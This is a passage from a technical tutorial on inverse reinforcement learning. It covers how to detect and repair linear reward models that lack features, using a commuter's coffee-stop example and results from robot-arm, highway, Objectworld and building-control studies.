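| Route | Commuter | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 15% | 30% |
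| Early stop | 40% | 25% |
| Late stop | 40% | 25% |
| Both stops | 5% | 21% |

The weighted sum loses about 0.205 in average log-probability per trip. Adding the product of the two features removes this loss, and estimating the extra weight from 100 training trips loses only about 0.005, so the flexible reward should score clearly higher.

The analyst also needs enough held-out trips to see the difference. The gap between the two log-probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.56 across trips, so the average gap reaches twice its standard error after about 30 trips. For smaller misfits, the number of trips needed is roughly eight divided by the loss per trip, so detecting a loss of 0.005 would take about 1,600 trips.

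The weighted sum may predict better only because the alternative has too many weights for the data, as in the earlier comparison of 5 features with 200. Better prediction therefore justifies using the short list of features to predict with the data at hand, but it doesn't establish that the expert's reward is linear in those features.

A tie between the two rewards can also mislead, because both may be unable to fit the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter passes two cafés, decides at each whether to stop, and stops at exactly one, the first on half of days and the second on the other half. A reward that depends only on her location and action has to treat the two decisions as independent coin tosses, however flexible it is. It gives each of her actual trips a probability of 1/4, the same as the weighted sum does. A policy fitted directly to her actions that also takes into account whether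 she has already stopped gives each trip 1/2. Such a policy is therefore worth including in the comparison, even if nobody intends to use it.

### How rational the expert appears to be

When no weighting explains the expert's choices, a maximum-entropy fit can only model them as random, as it did with the commuter's coffee stops. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this effect as a warning sign. It splits the weights into a direction θ, a vector of length one that describes what the person cares about, and a number β that describes how consistently she pursues it. The model is otherwise the maximum-entropy path model, with weights −βθ because the features count as costs.

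At β = 0 the person moves at random, and as β grows her behaviour approaches the optimum. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ. They start by giving equal probability to 19 directions of θ and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. If low values of β fit the demonstrations best for every direction, none of these weightings explains them well.

The test used a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The model's three features were speed of motion, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop.

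In one task, participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct direction. In the demonstration that Bobu and colleagues single out, the most likely β was 100. For all twelve together, the most likely β was about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop, but the method still found the correct direction.

In another task, they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the model had no feature for this. The probability spread over all directions and concentrated on the lowest values of β, as intended. Pooling all twelve demonstrations made this pattern stronger.

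The signal failed when Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position. Participants were again told to avoid the body, but some of their paths now also kept away from the laptop. From those paths, the model inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a path that did not avoid the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. When all twelve demonstrations were combined, confidence stayed low, although the laptop hypothesis came out slightly ahead. A listed feature can therefore stand in for a missing one until some demonstration distinguishes the two.

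A false alarm is also possible, even when the right feature is on the list. When the task was to keep the cup close to the table, the optimal path dropped to the table at once and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy and gave no clear answer. All twelve demonstrations together identified the right feature with a reasonably high β.

The same idea works for corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

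$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here u is the actual push, u* is the least effortful one, k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ is the penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down. If she is trying to turn the cup upright instead, most of her effort appears wasted under a model whose only feature is height. In recordings from twelve more people, the estimate was significantly higher when the model had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

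They then had twelve participants correct two robots, a cautious one that used the estimate to decide how much to learn from each push and one that learned fully from every push. When the correction concerned a feature outside the model, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, the robots did not differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at the task. Recognising that a feature is missing prevents the robot from learning something false, but doesn't enable it to learn what the person wanted.

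The size of β depends on the units and the task, so Bobu and colleagues recommend using a few simulated trajectories to set the threshold for flagging a poor fit. They consider expressive models the biggest difficulty, because with more features, some weighting is more likely to explain any one demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations can then reveal the poor fit. Their experiments used only a few features.

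### Changing the conditions

A reward can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose the analyst sees the commuter make only the early stop, route (1, 0). The weights (1, −1) give that route a value of 1, the routes with no stop or both stops a value of 0, and the route with only the late stop a value of −1. Her choice is optimal under these weights, and no other weights of the same length separate it from the alternatives by a wider margin. If we multiply the weights by five, the maximum-entropy model predicts her route with a probability of about 99%. She takes the same route on her held-out trips, and she appears highly rational.

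Then roadworks close route (1, 0). Her best remaining route has only the late stop and is worth 1 to her, but the fitted weights rank it last. A planner that uses them will choose either no stop, which leaves her 1 worse off than the late stop would, or both stops, which leaves her 2 worse off.

Such a failure can occur because the features are inadequate, as they are here, or because the demonstrations have not settled the weights. Another commuter might have a truly linear reward with weights of 1 and −0.1. She too would take only the early stop before the closure, but afterwards she would make both stops, even though the weights (1, −1) give both stops no more reward than none. The analyst can tell which cause applies by refitting the weights to a commuter's behaviour from both before and after the closure. For the second commuter, the weights (1, −0.1) explain both periods. For the first,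 choosing the late stop over no stop and over both stops adds the differences (0, 1) and (−1, 0). These complete the set of four differences that cancels, so only the zero reward fits.

Theorems about transfer deal with unsettled weights and assume that the features are adequate. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an analyst who can choose the transition probabilities under which the expert demonstrates. Their guarantees assume that:

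- the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the same weights apply in every environment;
- the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, with a known degree of randomness. (If she is not, there is an additional error proportional to how far she falls short.)

Under these assumptions, the loss in each available environment shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss in a new environment has a second term, which comes from combinations of weights that matter there but that none of the demonstration environments reveals. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce this term.

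Their experiments show how large this term can be. They used random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions and gave every state and action its own indicator. The features could therefore express any reward, and every failure came from weights the demonstrations had not determined. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree, learning in only one gave a loss of 0.182, cycling through all ten gave 0.032, and choosing the most informative one each time gave 0.029. When the training environments differed unevenly, the losses were 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126 respectively, so the choice of environment mattered much more.

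Their selection rule can also help choose a test. It favours environments in which behaviour depends strongly on the combinations of weights that the data leave uncertain. Closing the commuter's favourite route would force her to reveal a new preference, so it is a better choice than closing a route she never uses, which would test nothing. But the rule measures uncertainty only about features on the list, so the analyst has to think of conditions that would expose a missing feature himself.

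Experiments in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) give a reason for caution about skipping these checks and judging the reward by how well it serves its final purpose. In their simulation, an algorithm sets the insulation and airflow in a building with eight zones, and a separate controller runs the heating and cooling. The algorithm infers the controller's reward from its behaviour and uses it to predict how the controller will respond to changes in the building. The basic reward model is a weighted sum of squared temperature deviations and squared control inputs. Kusaka and colleagues made the features or weights wrong in several ways and recorded the algorithm's own return, averaged over a few runs. Values closer to zero are better.

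| Reward model | Return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Missing interactions between zones | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Three largest weights fixed at true values | −141.4 |
| Two redundant features | −131.8 |
| Five redundant features | −130.9 |
| No allowance for the controller's response | −153.2 |

Leaving out the interactions made no noticeable difference. Fixing three weights at 1 when their true values were 8, 3 and 8 didn't either, probably because the data contained little information about them and the method discards such directions anyway. Redundant features did very little harm.

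These results are encouraging if the goal is only to control the building well, but they are weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. With the interactions present, an algorithm given the controller's true reward did much worse, with returns of −155.8 to −171.4. Its exact calculations produced unstable updates, whereas the inferred reward was smoother and easier to optimise. Fixing the largest weights at their true values also lowered the return, while fixing others at false values did not. In this setting, a higher return evidently doesn't mean a more accurate reward, so a good return can't rule out a missing interaction.

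### Missing features or a mistaken expert

All of these tests assume some relation between what the expert wants and what she does. If that assumption is wrong, her behaviour can fail a test even though the features are complete. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β may mean that a feature is missing or that their model of human choice is wrong, and that their method can't distinguish between the two.

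Suppose a commuter enjoys every coffee equally, so her reward is exactly a + b and two stops would be worth 2, but it has never occurred to her that she could stop twice. She stops early on half of days and late on the other half, exactly like the commuter who can't tolerate two coffees. The separability test fails, the held-out likelihood is poor, and she appears to choose at random. An analyst who concludes that a feature is missing will add the product ab and arrive at the weights (1, 1, −3), which fit perfectly and pass every test on the same choices. But the new reward assigns −1 to two stops, so a planner that uses it will never offer her the two-stop route, which she would like best.

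Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a wrong model of the expert is harmless. The analyst's model predicts a behaviour for each possible reward, and he looks for a reward whose predicted behaviour matches what he sees. The error is harmless if the reward he finds is always equivalent to the true one. The paper considers two definitions of equivalence, that both rewards have the same optimal policies or that both rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the analyst would find an equivalent reward if his model were correct. Skalse and Abate prove that the error is then harmless exactly when the expert acts as the model would predict for some reward equivalent to her own.

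For example, if the commuter is only half as consistent as the analyst thinks, she acts as his model predicts for a commuter with half her rewards. Halving the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so his mistake does no harm. By contrast, if she overlooks the second café, she acts as the model predicts for rewards of 0, 1, 1 and −1. Her true rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which rank the policies differently. More trips of the same kind would not help, because Skalse and Abate's analysis describes what an algorithm learns from unlimited data.

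Their definition covers only behaviour that the analyst's model can reproduce with some reward. The fit is then perfect, so no measure of fit can reveal a problem. The problem is worse with flexible rewards. If the reward has a free parameter for every state-action pair, a maximum-entropy model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so a mistaken assumption about the expert's rationality distorts the inferred reward without worsening the fit. A reward built from a few features can reproduce fewer policies, so the same mistake is more likely to cause a poor fit, even if the cause remains unclear.

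In the building simulation, for example, Kusaka and colleagues also made the controller react too weakly, by between 5% and 35%. Their method still assumed an optimal controller, but it inferred a reward that accounted for the weak reactions, and the return improved to −123.3 at 5% and −99.7 at 35%. The return of an algorithm with the true reward and the same mistaken assumption stayed between −152 and −154. The inferred reward was clearly more useful for predicting this controller, but its correlation with the true reward was only between 0.70 and 0.82, so it would be a doubtful guide to what the controller should do.

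Skalse and Abate note that human behaviour differs observably from data generated with the standard models, so this problem occurs in practice. They describe attempts to reduce it by adding detail to the model of the expert by hand or by learning the model from data. Sometimes a well-chosen experiment is enough. If the analyst offers only two routes, one with no stops and one that stops at both cafés, the commuter can hardly overlook the second café. She will take the route without stops if she can't tolerate two coffees, and the other if she had just never thought of stopping twice.

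## Building better features while keeping the weighted sum

When a test shows that a feature is missing, the analyst can often add it and keep the weighted sum, as with the product ab for the commuter's coffee stops. The general strategy is to put all the nonlinearity into the features and then fit only their weights. The reward is still linear in the weights, so the min-max loss is still convex in them and matching feature expectations still guarantees the expert's return. Both results assume fixed features, so they don't cover the search for those features.

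The search for features can be enormous. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), look for conjunctions, which are features equal to 1 when several yes-or-no conditions all hold. Each of M basic conditions can appear in a conjunction, appear negated, or be absent, so there are $3^M$ possible conjunctions. Their simulated highway has 31 conditions, describing the car's speed, its lane and its distance from four kinds of vehicle. That gives about $6 \times 10^{14}$ conjunctions.

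### Growing features from the demonstrations

One way to narrow the search is to look at where the current reward goes wrong. In 2007 Ratliff and colleagues did this by adding boosting to maximum margin planning, a method that fits weights so that the expert's path beats the alternatives by a margin. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in a supplement:

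1. Fit the weights of the current features.
2. Compute the best path under the fitted reward plus a bonus for departing from the expert's path.
3. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to tell the states on that path from the states on the expert's.
4. Add the classifier's output as a new feature and repeat.

Suppose the current weights on the commuter's two coffee stops are both positive. The planner makes both stops, but the commuter makes only one. A tree that splits on the early stop and then the late one can separate (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its output is the missing feature, the product ab, and the next fit can give it a negative weight.

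*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) summarises FIRL, Levine and colleagues' method, which alternates between two phases. The optimisation phase uses the current features to find a reward whose optimal policy agrees with the demonstrations. The fitting phase then grows a regression tree that makes finer distinctions wherever the old features were too coarse. Each leaf of the tree is a conjunction of the yes-or-no answers that lead to it.

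The supplement compares the methods on a simulated highway. The table gives the results for a "lawful" expert, who drives fast but not in the right lane.

| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosting, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosting, starting from one lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 |
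| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning without boosting | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Boosting from the full list of features gained nothing. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which boosting cannot remove. Boosting helped more when it started from a single speed feature that they knew to be relevant, and the resulting policy matched the expert's average speed to three decimals. But the policy sometimes sped in the right lane, a failure that the average speed doesn't reveal. FIRL did best in the comparison, which its inventors ran, but it still chose the wrong action more than a fifth of the time.

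A year later Levine and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a nonlinear reward function, modelled with Gaussian processes. Choi and Kim kept the weighted sum and used Bayesian inference to choose the conjunctions. Their prior allows any number of conjunctions but favours a small number, each with few conditions. In the likelihood, they assume that the probability of the expert taking an action grows exponentially with the action's optimal value. The algorithm makes small random changes, such as adding a condition, negating one or adjusting a weight, and tends to keep the changes that explain the demonstrations better.

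Each change to the reward creates a new planning problem, because the likelihood depends on the optimal values. With 31 conditions and four conjunctions, the algorithm evaluates up to about 300 changes in one sweep through the variables, and it makes many sweeps.

In simulations, this method had a lower expected value difference than FIRL. On the earlier grid of coloured objects, it needed four features while FIRL produced 21, because FIRL puts each state in exactly one leaf, whereas Choi and Kim's conjunctions can overlap. Compared with the Gaussian-process method, it performed about as well on that grid when the expert was optimal, better when she acted at random a fifth of the time, and slightly worse on the highway.

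### How a search uses up data

Choi and Kim report four features, all short enough to inspect. In their version of the grid, the true reward was 1 near both colours, −2 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere.

| Weight | Learned feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
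| 0.51 | At least 9 cells from colour 3 |

The first two features are exactly right. The other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. With these weights, a cell near colour 1 alone has a reward of −18.82 if an object of colour 3 is close by and −11.02 if not. The penalty is 2.2 times the gain from being near both colours in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. The true ratio is always 2. This error does little harm on a grid where colour 3 is nearly always close, but it could matter on one where colour 3 is rare. An analyst who can read the features might notice and delete the last two.

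Mistakes of this kind become likely when there are many candidate features and few demonstrations. The 31 highway conditions allow 1,860 conjunctions of two. If the expert made ten independent choices between two options by tossing a coin, each conjunction would have a 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten, so on average 1.8 of the 1,860 would do so. With twenty choices, the average falls to about 0.002.

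The final reward in this example has a single weight, but counting it as one parameter would greatly understate the variance, because the analyst also chose its feature from 1,860 candidates. He can guard against this by testing the feature on trips he didn't look at while choosing it.

### Features derived from the expert's policy

Metelli and colleagues' method, Compatible Reward IRL, derives the features from the expert's policy. It doesn't need a list of conditions, the transition probabilities or repeated planning. The method uses the fact that if the expert's policy has adjustable parameters θ and is the best of its kind, a small change in θ can't improve its return, so the gradient of the return is zero.

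The analyst begins by fitting a policy $\pi_\theta$ with behavioural cloning. The policy gradient theorem then turns the condition into an equation for the values of her actions:

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a) = 0$$

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times that she takes action a in state s, which he estimates from the demonstrations. Q(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and then following her policy. The equation is linear in Q, so its solutions form a space, and standard linear algebra gives basis functions for it, called the value features.

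Take a driver who makes one decision per trip. She keeps a short gap to the car ahead on a quarter of trips, a medium gap on half and a long gap on a quarter. The analyst's policy class has one parameter θ, which multiplies the relative frequency of long gaps by $e^\theta$ and that of short gaps by $e^{-\theta}$. Her behaviour corresponds to θ = 0, where the derivative of log π is −1 for a short gap, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a long one. The condition becomes

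$$-\tfrac{1}{4}Q(\text{short}) + \tfrac{1}{4}Q(\text{long}) = 0,$$

so short and long gaps must be equally valuable. If we write p for their common value and q for the value of a medium gap, the possible values are (p, q, p).

The second phase turns value features into reward features. It subtracts the state's average value under the expert's policy from the value of each action, which gives the action's advantage. If the expert's policy is optimal for the original reward, potential shaping implies that it is also optimal when the advantage is used as the reward. For the driver, the average is (p + q)/2, and subtracting it leaves some multiple of (−1, 1, −1).

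A zero gradient can also occur at a minimum, so it doesn't determine the sign of this multiple. The third phase uses second derivatives to determine it. With the reward (−1, 1, −1), the driver's return falls by about $\theta^2/4$ when θ moves away from zero. The return would rise by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the method selects (−1, 1, −1), which implies that she likes medium gaps.

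In larger problems many reward features remain, and Metelli and colleagues look for the combination that most penalises deviations from the expert's policy. An exact search is too slow for most real problems, so they discard every feature whose return curves up in some directions and down in others, and reverse the sign of any feature whose return curves only upwards. They then weight each remaining feature in proportion to how sharply its return curves downwards. They acknowledge that discarding features can rule out the best combination.

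The analyst no longer chooses reward features, but his choice of policy class now limits which rewards can be recovered, much as the choice of features did. If he gives each gap its own parameter, a driver who randomises freely can be optimal only if all three gaps are equally valuable, so every advantage is zero and the recovered reward is zero too. More generally, Metelli and colleagues show that more policy parameters leave a smaller space of rewards, and warn that a very flexible policy may lead to overfitting.

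They tested the method by training new policies on the learned rewards. In a taxi simulation with 100 demonstrations, a standard learning algorithm reached good performance faster with the recovered reward than with the true one. In a control problem with a single policy parameter, the method used 20 demonstrations and got closer to the expert's parameter than a rival method that used the correct features, the squares of the state and the action. In a third simulation, with 20 demonstrations from an expert who acted at random a tenth of the time, the learned policy did better than behavioural cloning.

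Metelli and colleagues call it unexpected that the recovered reward led to faster learning than the true reward. This may be partly because advantages give immediate feedback on each action, while a taxi driver's true reward may arrive only at the end of a trip. Faster learning doesn't show that the recovered reward is accurate, and shaping makes it less suitable for a new environment. The shaping terms include the average value of the next state under the old transition probabilities. If a road closes, those averages change, the terms no longer cancel, and the old advantages may lead the learner to the wrong route.

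*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) presents a method that automatically picks relevant state features for continuous control problems with many state variables, so that people can still understand the reward.

### Features that people teach

Demonstrations have to show both what matters to the expert and how much. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, learn the two separately. A person first teaches each feature by itself, then gives a few demonstrations or corrections, which determine the weights.

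She teaches a feature with what they call feature traces. For closeness to a laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems safe. She doesn't have to put a number on closeness, only to make sure that it falls along the way. A small neural network φ then learns to give earlier states on a trace higher values than later ones. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the training maximises

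$$P(s \text{ scores higher than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

A second term pulls the starting points of all traces towards one value and the end points towards another. A trace of 31 states, the average length in their comparisons, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give the network 4,650 comparisons. (These overlap heavily and carry less information than 4,650 separate judgements would.)

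Once a person has taught the features, maximum-entropy IRL fits their weights. The same method can also add features to a list already in use. If the person pushes the robot and the estimated consistency β is below a threshold, the robot stops and she teaches it a new feature. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, which the robot then updates using her original push.

In the user study, twelve people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated robot arm three features: height above a table, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person. They worked online, dragging the arm with a mouse to give ten traces per feature. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features that the researchers had taught (p = 0.096). Twelve people may be too few to detect a real difference, though, and Bobu and colleagues expect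 that there is one.

They compared the resulting rewards with those of deep maximum-entropy IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from demonstrations. The network's inputs were 27 coordinates of the robot's joints and nearby objects, plus the outputs of any features already on the list. In the first setting, the list lacked one relevant feature. The feature-teaching method received up to ten traces, and deep IRL received up to ten demonstrations. In the second setting, the list started empty, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. The feature-teaching method received up to ten traces per feature, plus one to three demonstrations, while deep IRL received up to ten demonstrations per feature. A demonstration was about twice as long as a trace, so deep IRL had more data points.

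| Setting | Teachers of the features | Error in the reward compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One feature missing | Researchers | Lower (p < 0.0001) |
| One feature missing | Participants | Lower (p < 0.0001) |
| All features missing | Researchers | Lower (p < 0.0001) |
| All features missing | Participants | No significant difference |

Deep IRL had one advantage in the comparisons with participants, because its demonstrations came from experts using the real arm. But the researchers also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights for the participants' features. Bobu and colleagues think people would have taught better features on the real arm, which would make the last result less discouraging. Noise may also add up across three features in a way that it does not with one.

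The tests favoured taught features in a more basic way, because the true reward was always a weighted sum of those features, so the linear last step introduced no bias. The participants also knew which features to teach. Someone who only senses that the robot is doing something wrong would first have to work out what is missing, and Bobu and colleagues point out that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to show with a trace.

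The benefit came from the teaching, not from linearity alone. Linear weights fitted to between one and ten random neural-network features consistently produced worse rewards than deep IRL.

Even with human teaching, a network can easily learn to rely on the wrong joint, because an arm's joints move together. When Bobu and colleagues supplied both the 27 positions and nine numbers for the hand's orientation, the errors rose, most clearly for two of the six features they tested. They therefore trained each feature on either positions or orientation. An automatic rule that compared the two on held-out traces chose correctly in about 85% of experiments. Their most complicated feature, which discourages the arm from passing between two objects, lost its finer detail with 27 inputs but recovered it with only the nine relevant ones, so someone still had to decide which raw numbers a feature could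 depend on.

### Features derived from stated objectives

In their August 2026 framework, Shi and Knox turn people's stated goals into measurable outcomes, such as trip duration. Some outcomes cause others, so measuring all of them would be wasteful. Shi and Knox graph these causal links and, among the sets of outcomes that cover everything of interest, look for the one that takes the least effort to measure. An outcome is covered if it is in the set, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered.

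Suppose a taxi company wants to account for trip time and passenger discomfort. Trip time costs 1 to record, and its two causes, route length and congestion, cost 1 and 3. Surveying passengers about discomfort costs 10, but its only cause in the graph, hard braking, costs 2 to record. The cheapest way to account for both is to record trip time and hard braking, for a total of 3. Shi and Knox show that a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the cheapest set of features efficiently in larger graphs.

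Covering an outcome in this sense doesn't ensure that a weighted sum can represent it. If trip time were expensive to record, the procedure might replace it with distance and average speed, which determine it completely. But time is distance divided by speed, so the time added by extra distance depends on speed. Ten extra kilometres take 15 minutes at 40 km/h and 7.5 minutes at 80 km/h. The selection step can therefore create an interaction between features that wasn't there before.

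Shi and Knox then fit linear weights by asking people to compare invented trips. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin, and the algorithm chooses questions that cut the remaining region roughly in half. If earlier answers show that a commuter values a dollar at between two and three minutes, a good next question is whether she would pay $4 to save ten minutes. If she would, a dollar is worth at most 2.5 minutes to her, and if not, at least 2.5. For n features, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial region and ε the tolerated error. With five features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the number of questions is about 31 times a constant factor.

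The algorithm never asks about something that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. The paper counts this as a strength, but it also prevents the algorithm from detecting when a linear reward doesn't fit. The commuter, for example, likes one coffee and dislikes two. The default version assumes that more of each feature is better, so it only has to ask whether she prefers the early stop or the late one. She is indifferent, so the algorithm gives both stops about the same positive weight, and a planner sends her to both cafés, which is her worst route. Asking whether she would like a second coffee after the first would reveal the problem, but the algorithm never asks because its linear reward already implies that she would.

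Shi and Knox add one reason for linearity to Ng and Russell's and the two practical ones already mentioned: techniques such as successor features depend on it. These are good reasons to prefer a linear reward when one fits. They don't show that the outcomes chosen in the first two steps make it fit, and Shi and Knox report no experiments that would test this.

### Features from earlier training

Successor features are feature expectations computed separately for each state and first action:

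$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right]$$

With a linear reward, the value of taking action a in state s and then following π is $w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$. Someone who has learned $\psi^\pi$ can therefore evaluate π under new weights with one multiplication per feature. Finding a better policy for those weights may still require more learning.

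*Basis For Intentions* uses this structure in an algorithm called BASIS. Before seeing the expert, a program practises many tasks in the same domain with ordinary reinforcement learning and learns successor features from them. These features are meant to form a basis for the goals someone might have in that domain, so that a few demonstrations are enough to infer a new goal. The program therefore does much of the work of finding features during practice instead of relying on the demonstrations. This works best if the practice tasks resemble what the expert wants, since there is little reason to expect a feature for a second cup of coffee if no practice task involves coffee.

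Pretrained features can also make Bayesian inference much cheaper. Brown and colleagues took this approach in 2020, learning from preferences between trajectories. They kept a pretrained network fixed and inferred only the weights of its last layer. If $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the total features of two trajectories, a common model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \Phi_A}}{e^{w \cdot \Phi_A} + e^{w \cdot \Phi_B}}.$$

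The analyst runs the network once on each trajectory and stores the feature totals. Testing a new set of weights then takes only one weighted sum per trajectory, with no planning or further runs of the network. For 100 trajectories and 64 features, each test takes 6,400 multiplications, so 100,000 tests take 640 million, which a laptop can handle easily. Choi and Kim's sampler, by contrast, has to solve a planning problem for each new reward it tests.

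The samples show how uncertain the weights are given the features, but not whether the network's last layer contains the right features. If the layer leaves out something the person cares about, more preferences will make the samples agree more closely on a wrong reward.

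## Replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear reward

With a nonlinear reward, the analyst does not have to identify missing feature interactions in advance. The analyst supplies features, or just the raw state, and the method learns the function that maps them to a reward. The first such methods used boosting and Gaussian processes, and most later ones use neural networks. Many keep the maximum-entropy model of the expert and change only the form of the reward.

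### Gaussian-process IRL

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In the method that Levine and colleagues introduced in 2011, it encodes the expectation that states with similar features have similar rewards. A function called the kernel measures how similar two states with feature vectors x and y are:

$$k(x, y) = c\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j (x_j - y_j)^2\Big)$$

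The constant c sets how widely rewards tend to vary. The method learns each $\lambda_j$, the relevance weight of feature j, from the demonstrations. If $\lambda_j$ is zero, two states that differ only in feature j must have the same reward. If it is large, two states that differ even slightly in that feature can have very different rewards.

The method stores a list of rewards u at selected points, usually the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. For any other state x, it predicts the reward $k_x^\top K^{-1}u$, where K holds the similarities between the stored points and $k_x$ holds their similarities to x. It can therefore assign rewards on a map where nobody has given a demonstration. To fit the rewards and the kernel together, it maximises

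$$\log P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{reward}) - \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top K^{-1}u - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K| - \text{penalties on the kernel}.$$

The first term is the usual maximum-entropy likelihood. The second penalises rewards that change sharply between similar states. The third favours kernels with few relevant features, because the determinant |K| is small when the stored points are strongly correlated.

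The commuter's four coffee routes show how this limits overfitting. With c and both relevance weights set to 1, two routes that differ in one stop have a similarity of 0.61, and two that differ in both have a similarity of 0.37. The kernel can represent any four rewards, including her 0, 1, 1 and −1. But the second term penalises a pure interaction about four times as heavily as a linear effect of the same size, so the method favours a roughly additive reward until the demonstrations provide enough evidence for an interaction.

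On its own, the third term would let the objective rise without limit as all the relevance weights shrink to zero and the reward becomes flat. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that stops the stored points from becoming completely dependent on one another. A further penalty, the sum of $\log(1 + \lambda_j)$, pushes the weights of marginal features towards zero.

The basic kernel favours smooth rewards and does poorly with thresholds, such as the 20-metre gap below which the driver feels unsafe. To handle thresholds, the method first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve and learns the curve's centre and steepness. This makes the fit harder because once a curve is steep, moving its centre slightly hardly changes the likelihood, so the search can get stuck with the threshold in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues needed random restarts to find good solutions consistently.

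### Objectworld and the highway

Linear maximum-entropy IRL failed to express an interaction between two colours in Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction. Every object had an inner and an outer colour, but only two outer colours affected the reward. With two possible colours, the features were either four distances or 128 yes-or-no indicators of distance.

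Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps. They repeated each test on eight random maps and also tried every learned reward on four new maps. With 16 or more demonstrations, planning with the Gaussian-process reward worked as well as planning with the true reward, so the expected value difference was close to zero. Linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more demonstrations and with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, but it did worse than the Gaussian-process method at every number of demonstrations.

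In the highway test, the driver goes as fast as possible but, within two car lengths of a police vehicle, slows to at most double the speed of traffic. A linear reward has to value speed equally whether or not the police are near. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian-process method was modestly better than the others on the training road but much better on new roads. The linear reward had apparently fitted the training road using features that didn't matter to the driver. Demonstrations by people, who drove imperfectly, gave similar results to simulated ones.

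Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tests that are hard for linear rewards. They expect linear maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as their nonlinear method when the analyst already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward. The results therefore show how much worse linear IRL can do when the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, but not how often this happens with real rewards.

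### Passing the gradient back through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$ and split the maximum-entropy gradient into two factors:

$$\text{gradient} = \sum_s \big[\text{expert's visits to } s - \text{model's visits to } s\big]\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

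The first factor shows which states need a higher or lower reward. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter of a network affects its output, computes the second factor. If the reward is w · φ(s), the second factor is φ(s), and the formula gives the gap in feature expectations.

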